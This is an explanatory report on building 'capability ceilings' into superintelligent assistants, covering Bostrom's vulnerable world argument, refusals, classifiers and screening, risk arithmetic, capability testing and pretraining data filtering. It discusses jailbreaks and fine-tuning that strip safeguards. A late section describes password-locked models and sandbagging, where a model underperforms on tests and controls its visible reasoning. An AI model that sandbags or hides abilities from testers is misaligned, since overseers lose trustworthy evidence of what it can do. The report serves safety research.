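# Capability ceilings in superintelligent assistants given to everyone

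## Why anyone would limit an assistant that everyone has

A capability ceiling is a limit on what an AI model can do in one field. The model lacks the ability, rather than having it and withholding it. A model with a ceiling on pathogen design could tutor a student in genetics or help a doctor choose an antibiotic, but it could not design a pathogen, whoever asked and however they phrased the request. Nobody has yet built a superintelligent assistant with such a ceiling. The existing evidence comes from small models that researchers trained for the purpose and from the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026.

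More than one AI company now plans to give every person an assistant far more capable than any human expert. Each assistant would work for its own principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Nearly all principals would want help with ordinary things like their health or their work. A very few would want to kill as many people as they could, and they would have the same assistant as everyone else. Making the assistants more obedient does not help, because an assistant that faithfully pursues its principal's goals would also do so for a would-be mass murderer.

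### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck.

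Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. Secrecy would fail, because Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without hinting at the reason, and others would find the method anyway. A ban on physics research would delay the discovery only briefly, because the expelled students would try to guess the secret. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would mean dismantling civilisation. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under strict surveillance, without electricity or glass.

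Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the world today, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone abhors, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would use destructive power even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which in a population of eight billion is over 8,000 people.

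How dangerous a capability is depends on how easily people can use it and how much harm it can do. If a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent in that time that can kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. This is why pathogens come first on most lists of what an assistant should be unable to help with.

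He considers four ways out, one of which is to restrict technological development. Stopping it altogether is hardly realistic, and he thinks doing so would itself be a catastrophe, but it can make sense to hold back especially dangerous work while speeding up protective work.

Another is to change people's motives, and he expects little of it. Some technologies would need only one willing user anywhere on Earth. Even where the threshold is higher, halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. Suppose the number of attackers it takes to ruin civilisation could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten. Halving the supply of attackers shifts it by about a third of one power of ten, which will seldom carry it below the line. (The same reasoning bears on how tight a ceiling has to be.)

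That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which Bostrom thinks could provide general protection. He imagines a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings in real time. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. It would also require strong global governance, since the pandemic could start in a single state that refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom deliberately leaves most of the arguments against this out of the paper and gives no overall verdict on whether the world should do it.

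A ceiling on everyone's assistant is a narrow form of the first response because it restricts one technology. Bostrom argues that disaster follows when enough of the people willing to cause destruction are also able to. A ceiling would reduce that overlap without changing anyone's character or monitoring anyone at home, which makes it more appealing than the freedom tag. But Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can independently rediscover whatever a censor hides. A superintelligent assistant would be very good at helping them do so.

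Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Before the journal version of Bostrom's paper appeared, the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. His warning applies more to worldwide surveillance than to a limit built into a product, at least until someone has to stop other companies from selling the product without the limit.

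### What an assistant changes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which the same person rarely has. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill and discipline. If everyone had a superintelligent assistant, Amodei argues, the loner would gain a virologist's ability.

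The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much skill has mattered. The cult had money and determination, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay on proliferation, attributes these failures to a poor understanding of the materials, the sort of gap a capable assistant could fill. A model's uplift is how much it adds to what a person could do by other available means. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success, and models have become a good deal stronger since.

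Amodei himself raises a decent objection to this argument. People who are able to carry out an attack may not choose to. A pathogen is hard to aim and may infect the attacker, and most disturbed people lack the patience for months of careful work. Attacks might therefore stay much rarer than ability alone would suggest. Amodei thinks this is flimsy protection, since some terrorists are patient and a rare motive needs to arise only once. Nobody has good numbers on this. The objection is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but even a few would be too many with a weapon that spreads on its own.

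### The case for giving it to everyone

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg set out the goal of giving every person a superintelligent assistant to direct as they like. He contrasted this with a future in which a central system automates all valuable work and people live on a dole from its output. He wrote that a free society should aim to empower people as much as possible, but added that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

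A much longer letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August 2026. It appeals to freedom, arguing that no single system can be benevolent to everyone because people disagree about what a good life is. It also appeals to fairness. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, Zuckerberg expects the courts would work better than they do now. The letter gives most weight to the balance of power. Zuckerberg holds that any sole owner of superintelligence, whether a company, a government or the AI itself, would be bad for everyone else, and that many people with competing assistants would keep one another in check.

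OpenAI has a similar goal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as one of the company's three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The news site The Decoder pointed out that Altman's argument concerns access, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. The trade publication PPC Land similarly complained that Zuckerberg's letter compares a single owner with universal access and skips the case in between, where access is broad but unequal.

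Zuckerberg is wary of limiting what individuals' assistants can do. He argues that scientific and security skills also serve defence, and that restricting them leads towards centralisation, especially if other countries restrict less. This argument has some force in cybersecurity, where defenders with the same tool as attackers can find the same holes and patch them. But biology may not work this way. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people very quickly. If he is right, equal access does not produce a balance in biology, even though it might in court.

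Zuckerberg is less sure about biology. He notes that there are few precedents, wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. PPC Land observed that he attached no threshold or procedure to that commitment. Waiting for examples makes sense for small, frequent harms like fraud, but the first example involving a contagious pathogen could be catastrophic. Altman concedes more than Zuckerberg does. He writes that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that OpenAI may at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

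### Four barriers to one request

Under a capability ceiling, everyone would get the assistant, but in exchange no one's assistant could design pathogens, engineer weapons or do a short list of similar things. The target domain is the field in which the ability is missing. The retained abilities are everything the assistant should still do well, and the full-strength version is the same model, or an equally capable one, without the limit.

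A ceiling is easy to confuse with other safeguards that fail in different ways. For example, a user might ask for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily between people.

An assistant with a capability ceiling has nothing useful to offer a user who wants to build a weapon. It might reply that it does not know, or give a fluent but wrong answer. Even a cleverly phrased prompt cannot draw out knowledge that the model neither has nor can work out.

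Developers more commonly train an assistant to refuse certain requests. The assistant keeps the ability, though, and a user who disguises the request well may still get a competent answer. Anthropic's Claude models have a few absolute prohibitions of this sort, including one on helping to make biological weapons, but Amodei writes that all models can be tricked.

For that reason Anthropic added a separate program, called a classifier, that detects and blocks bioweapon-related output. The assistant may well start on a good answer that the user never receives. The classifier accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and it protects only while someone keeps it switched on.

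Trained refusal and the classifier are both use restrictions, which leave the ability in the model and block its use. The US government's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is based on what a model is able to do. (Dual-use knowledge or skill serves both protection and attack.) The definition covers models that could, for instance, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes that a model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to keep users away from the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse therefore does not take it out of the category, though a real ceiling might.

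The remaining barrier is outside the model. Even if the assistant answers in full, the user still needs physical material, which may mean ordering synthetic DNA from a company that can check the order against known pathogens and refuse it. Bostrom suggested limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, and Zuckerberg also expects physical components to be easier to control than knowledge. In practice the barrier has been weak. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no US federal rule required such screening, and he cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports mandatory screening as a complement to safeguards on the models.

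### What someone with a copy of the model can do

Which of these barriers survives depends on who holds the model and what they can do to it.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn text into more text. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights, but not in a form that anyone can simply read, and there is no separate section on a subject such as virology that could be deleted. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

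Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve later ones. The model learns biology at this stage, among other subjects, because the writing includes textbooks and papers. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers and reward the responses they prefer, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. To impose a ceiling, developers could keep dangerous material out of pretraining, or they could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the finished model, a process called unlearning.

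Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune an assistant to write notes in its house style. Fine-tuning a model to restore a missing ability or remove a safeguard is called adversarial fine-tuning, and the tamper resistance of a ceiling or safeguard is how much of this it withstands. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its use restrictions, for example by presenting the request as fiction, and it requires no access to the weights.

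Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. It has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop, according to Fox Business (*Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). The policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking. All four barriers can work at once on a company's own servers, but someone running the model on a laptop can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals, which leaves only the DNA company and the ceiling, if there is one. Zuckerberg also wants a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see what a user's assistant is doing. A classifier could perhaps still run in that mode, but nobody at Meta could review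 what it caught.

So a ceiling is worth adding only if it holds where use restrictions fail. That depends on whether developers can keep an ability out of a model, or remove it afterwards, without damaging the model's knowledge of medicine and ordinary biology, and on how much data and money it would take to train the ability back in. Superintelligence makes the problem harder, since a system able to make new discoveries might work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows, or read it elsewhere. If ceilings fail in that way, good use restrictions may work just as well for models that never leave a company's servers. Even a perfect ceiling would not protect anyone from a rival model without one, or from a customer or government that insisted on a version without the ceiling.

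## What a ceiling would have to achieve, and how to test for it

No ceiling will be perfect, so its designers need some idea of how good is good enough. Let *N* be the number of people who have an assistant, and *m* the share of them who are malicious and determined enough to attempt mass killing. Let *q* be the chance that one of those people gets round the ceiling in a given year, and *s* the chance that someone who gets round it goes on to cause a catastrophe. Then:

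expected catastrophes a year = *N* × *m* × *q* × *s*

As an example with made-up inputs, suppose *N* is 8 billion and *m* is 1 in 10 million, which gives 800 would-be mass murderers. Suppose also that *s* is 0.1, so one in ten succeeds once the assistant is willing and able to help. Without a ceiling, *q* is 1 and the formula gives 80 catastrophes a year. To limit this to 0.001 a year, or one catastrophe in a thousand years, *q* must be 0.001 ÷ (800 × 0.1), which is 1 in 80,000.

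Nobody knows the real inputs. With Bostrom's figure of over 8,000 potential attackers, *q* has to be below 1 in 800,000. The historical record suggests there are far fewer attackers, at least in biology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher Steph Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, although the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year. Still, the number of potential attackers is unlikely to be zero. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

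There is also a little evidence on *s*. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five biology laboratory tasks, some with a leading chatbot from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Transformer reports that only 5 to 7 per cent of either group finished the three core tasks, and that the chatbot made no significant difference. This suggests that *s* was small for an untrained person in 2025. It would rise with an assistant that coached better than any human instructor, but nobody knows by how much.

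### One method serves everyone

The figure of 1 in 80,000 is too lenient if the attackers can help one another, because once one of the 800 attackers finds a way round the ceiling and shares it, the other 799 can use it. That person could post the text of a jailbreak online, or share a copy of an open-weight model with the missing ability trained back in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

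If the 800 worked alone, each with a 1 in 80,000 chance a year of getting through, somebody would get through about once a century. That person would succeed one time in ten, which gives the target of one catastrophe in a thousand years. Now suppose somebody still gets through once a century but publishes the method. All 800 then have the ability that year, and the expected number of catastrophes is 80. Averaged over the century, this is 0.8 a year, or 800 times the target. To get back to 0.001 a year, the chance that anyone on Earth finds and spreads a method would have to be 1 in 80,000 a year.

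One could fairly object that the eightieth catastrophe adds less than the first. If the aim is only to keep the yearly chance of any catastrophe below 0.001, a shared breach can happen at most about once in a thousand years, because at least one of the 800 people trying to cause a catastrophe would almost certainly succeed with it. But hobbyists and researchers also look for breaches, for fun or to make a point, and a murderer can use what they publish. If a million people look for a method each year, each can have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

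A developer's mistake can also remove a safeguard for many users at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A ceiling avoids this kind of mistake because nobody has to switch it on, but any gap the developers leave in it will be in every copy of the model.

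### Drawing up the forbidden list

Companies already define the abilities they worry about, but they use these definitions to decide when to add safeguards rather than which abilities to remove. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. The threshold for novel weapons covers those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, could use the model in place of one of the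 few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, all the way from designing an agent to releasing it. The comparison is with a world that has nothing better than the AI models of 2023, so the bar does not rise as AI in general improves.

Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released to vetted users in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treats the model as able to help with known weapons but judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. Its reasons include the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

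A ceiling would have to keep a model below both thresholds, and each requires a different approach. Help with known weapons depends heavily on recorded facts, which developers could in principle keep from the model. Help with novel weapons depends more on scientific judgement. Mythos 5.1 stayed below that threshold because of weaknesses that every developer is trying to fix for the sake of ordinary research, and that a superintelligent assistant would not have.

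Companies disagree about what else belongs on the list. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but none for hacking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a company has to deal with them. OpenAI has a threshold for cybersecurity. In September 2026 it said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level and that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

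The definitions also change. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. It can do this without changing its models, because the threshold only determines which safeguards they get. A developer who had built the old definition into a model by leaving material out of its training might have to retrain it.

### Why the list stays open

Cryptography shows how quickly a new item can appear. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

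The matter had grown more serious by December, as the timeline in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) shows. On 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

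The two companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. All of these are use restrictions, which a company can add within days of a discovery. It would have been too late to build a ceiling into the training data, which the developers had to choose before they knew what the model could do. It is also unclear what they would have removed, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and a model that knew too little mathematics to find them would be a poor assistant to an engineer or a physicist.

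Finding the flaws also had a benefit. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities because early discovery gives defenders time to act, and both are now moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. If the models had had a ceiling on cryptography, the flaws would have remained for somebody else to find.

A capability ceiling has to name in advance the fields it limits, which is harder for a superintelligent assistant because it could open up fields that do not exist yet. Bostrom compares possible inventions to balls in an urn, and nobody can list the ones that have not been drawn. A rule could instead forbid an outcome, such as "anything that could kill a million people", which would cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. However, a model has to understand a danger to recognise it in a request, so a rule about outcomes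 can guide a refusal or a classifier but cannot set a ceiling on what the model understands.

### Vaccines and software flaws

Even a field that everyone agrees is dangerous includes useful work. Someone designing a vaccine has to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises, how the virus gets into cells, and which future changes might let it escape the vaccine. Someone trying to make the virus worse would want to know the same things, and they make up most of the science in both kinds of work. The vaccine designer also needs skills that are of little use to an attacker, such as choosing a dose and running a clinical trial, while the attacker, unlike the designer, has to think about release.

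Anthropic relied on this overlap when it tested Mythos 5.1. It had teams of PhD biologists and AI specialists spend 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. It wanted to learn whether generalists with the model could match leading specialists, which is the question behind the threshold for novel weapons. The generalists very nearly matched them, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. If a defensive task is a good test of an offensive ability, a ceiling that removed the offensive ability would probably damage the defensive one too.

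Use restrictions face the same overlap, but developers can adjust them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Vetted life scientists can apply for a version with looser safeguards, an arrangement known as trusted access. A model with a ceiling would lack the capability to begin with, so a vaccine researcher who needed it would have to use a different model.

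Software security has an even narrower gap between protection and attack. Defenders and attackers both look for mistakes in a program's code, such as a place where the program accepts more data than it has room for. Their work is identical until they have found and understood the flaw. Then the defender writes a patch, while the attacker writes code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. A careful defender may go further and build a harmless demonstration to prove that the flaw is real and deserves an urgent fix.

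Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but classifiers block riskier cyber work. A classifier can enforce this distinction because it judges each exchange separately. A ceiling would have to leave the model able to understand a flaw but unable to work out how to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can separate such closely intertwined abilities, and their example is offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity.

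### Testing for an ability

To test a ceiling, developers have to show that the model has lost the target ability and kept the abilities it was meant to keep. The simplest way is to use a multiple-choice test. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of 3,668 such questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, released in 2024 by the Center for AI Safety and its partners. It is called a proxy because it leaves out the most sensitive material and tests closely related knowledge instead. Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject should score about 25 per cent. A well-made ceiling would bring the WMDP score close to that while leaving scores on general science and medicine unchanged.

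Quizzes like this measure recall, so they can overstate a model's ability. A model that recalls every fact may still be unable to guide somebody through months of failed experiments. For a ceiling, it matters more that quizzes can also understate ability, since a model that recalls none of the facts may still work out an answer over several hours or look it up. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ignorant of biological threats answered questions about them well when given the relevant text. Scores can also be inflated because a model can sometimes pick the right option from the way the options are worded.

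Experts have therefore built harder tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about problems that come up in laboratory work, often with an image. Expert virologists average 22 per cent on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. Other tests give the model tools and a long task. Anthropic uses two of these, which cover the planning needed to acquire a pathogen, and regards an overall score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

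A test can look realistic and still measure the wrong thing. One Anthropic test checks whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past a supplier's screening. The company plans to drop it because the automatic grader may pass designs that would never work in biology and fail some that would. Human judges can disagree widely. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic describes, two thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. In an outside review of Anthropic's finding on novel weapons, MCNAIR noted how much the evidence depends on such human-intensive evaluations. These are slow, and they will be harder to run on a model that knows more than any available judge.

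Loss is a more sensitive measure than any quiz. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. For a passage of *T* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a passage is low when it predicts the passage well. Developers can compute the loss on virology papers that they want the model not to know and on medical papers that they want it to know. A successful ceiling raises the loss on the virology papers and leaves it unchanged on the medical ones. Loss reflects partial knowledge that a quiz misses, and refusals can't distort it because the model isn't answering a question. Its main drawback is that it averages over all the words in a passage. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, so a model could predict the paper fairly well and lack the few facts that matter, or know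 those facts and still have a high loss.

Raw losses are hard to interpret, so researchers sometimes convert them into an "effective compute slowdown". They train a series of ordinary models of increasing size and plot each one's loss on target text against the computation used to train it. From this curve, they read how much computation an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss as the model with the ceiling. If the model with the ceiling took 10²⁴ operations to train but predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 10²¹, the slowdown is a thousandfold (10²⁴ ÷ 10²¹).

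Even a large slowdown only postpones an ability, so it isn't a ceiling unless it grows along with the model. Suppose ordinary models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 10²⁹ operations and slowed a thousandfold would be as good at predicting the target text as an ordinary model at the danger point. A superintelligent model would presumably take a great deal of computation, so it could reach that point despite the slowdown.

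### When a low score hides an ability

All of these tests except loss depend on the model doing its best. The simplest reason it might not is that it has been trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the scores in several of its biology tests, so it ran those tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version refused or did worse than it could have on a small share of the tasks.

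A model can also hide an ability far more thoroughly. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a certain password. Testers without the password would have seen only the weak performance and might have concluded that the ability was missing.

Greenblatt and colleagues chose that behaviour for their models, but a capable model might come to underperform deliberately for its own reasons, which researchers call sandbagging. Knowing when it is being tested would help a model do this selectively, and Transformer notes that models seem increasingly able to tell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but the model was among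 the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, where testers would look for signs of sandbagging.

The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on the task and measure how fast it improves. If the ability is still in the weights, a little training should bring it out, whereas a model that never had it must learn it from scratch. With the password-locked models, a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance without the password. Testers can make the check stricter by training on one part of the target domain and testing on another. If the model improves on topics the fine-tuning didn't cover, it had probably learned them already. Testers can also compare it with a control, ideally a similar model that was never trained on the target material. If the model with the ceiling relearns no faster than the control, that is good evidence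 that the ability is absent.

Developers seldom run adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so. The results depend on the training data, the settings and the number of steps, and a model that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another. Nobody yet knows which attacks a tester has to try and which are redundant.

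This remedy may not work with superintelligence, because it relies on demonstrations and nobody can demonstrate an ability that no human has. Testers could instead reward the model for good answers, but someone would have to recognise a good answer, and there is no safe way to check whether a new weapon design would work. A model that was deliberately sandbagging could also avoid ever producing the answers that would earn the reward.

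Repeated testing also cannot reach the required precision. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 80,000 attempts succeed, testers need about 240,000 independent attempts without a success. Each attempt would have to match what a determined person could do in a year. Testing can show that a ceiling is bad, but evidence that it is good has to come largely from how the developers built it, starting with the model's training data.

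## Keeping the ability out during training

The most direct way to build a ceiling is to leave text about the target domain out of pretraining, but developers first have to find that text among hundreds of millions of documents. A paragraph on how a virus enters a cell may be in a nursing textbook that the model should learn from. Researchers have tried removing whole documents and single words. More recently, they have also trained models on the dangerous material with methods meant to stop them from retaining what they learn from it.

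### Leaving out documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of document filtering. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on ordinary web text and the others on the same text with threat-related biology removed. To decide what counted as threat-related, they used the WMDP quiz and about 24,000 scientific papers that the quiz's makers had collected on the subject.

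The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had picked from the papers because they seldom appear elsewhere. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, stayed in the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that estimated how likely each one was to concern the target domain. The filter discarded those that scored above a threshold. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, because the word search took little computation and settled most cases.

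A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version restored the classifier for the final stage and removed only 5 per cent of the documents there.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the quiz, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the two filtered models 34 and 35 per cent, where guessing gives 25. By this measure, filtering removed at most half of the model's lead over guessing. In a harder format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the score fell from 36 per cent to 27 with the milder filter and to 24, about chance, with the stricter one. General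 knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9 per cent, against 44.8 with the milder filter and 43.2 with the stricter one.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers over about 10,000 steps. The test was demanding because the quiz questions came from the same collection of papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Until then, safeguards added after pretraining, such as unlearning, had failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to break it, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

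EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, claims resistance rather than robustness, because the researchers expect that enough good data would undo the filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing this safeguard at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more, and they expect data to be the harder part. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on their papers and questions, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy like WMDP. The difficulty of collecting data gives some protection against a lone attacker, but not if one person collects the data and shares it.

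The filter did little to stop a model from using the missing text when someone supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, so the team added it to filtering. No combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could use this weakness by keeping the sensitive papers in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users. Those users would have a knowledgeable assistant without the company needing a second model.

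Other researchers found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in few documents, but not on general tendencies like rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If so, it should protect better against known weapons than against novel ones, which depend less on recorded facts.

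They also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, using papers that another model had rewritten with errors. This often raised the models' quiz scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on Anthropic's own training data to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built several classifiers and compared them on harmful and harmless documents that Claude had written for the test. The best classifier was a large model given a written definition of harmful content, but running it over all the data would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did nearly as well.

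As a compromise, the team had the small model flag documents and the large one check them. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team thinks this may be because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones it used to compare the classifiers. It ended up using only the small model.

With that filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, and scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant drop. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction, because it measures from the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

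(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model kept two-thirds of its already small lead over guessing. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the rest.

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some with viral proteins and some without.

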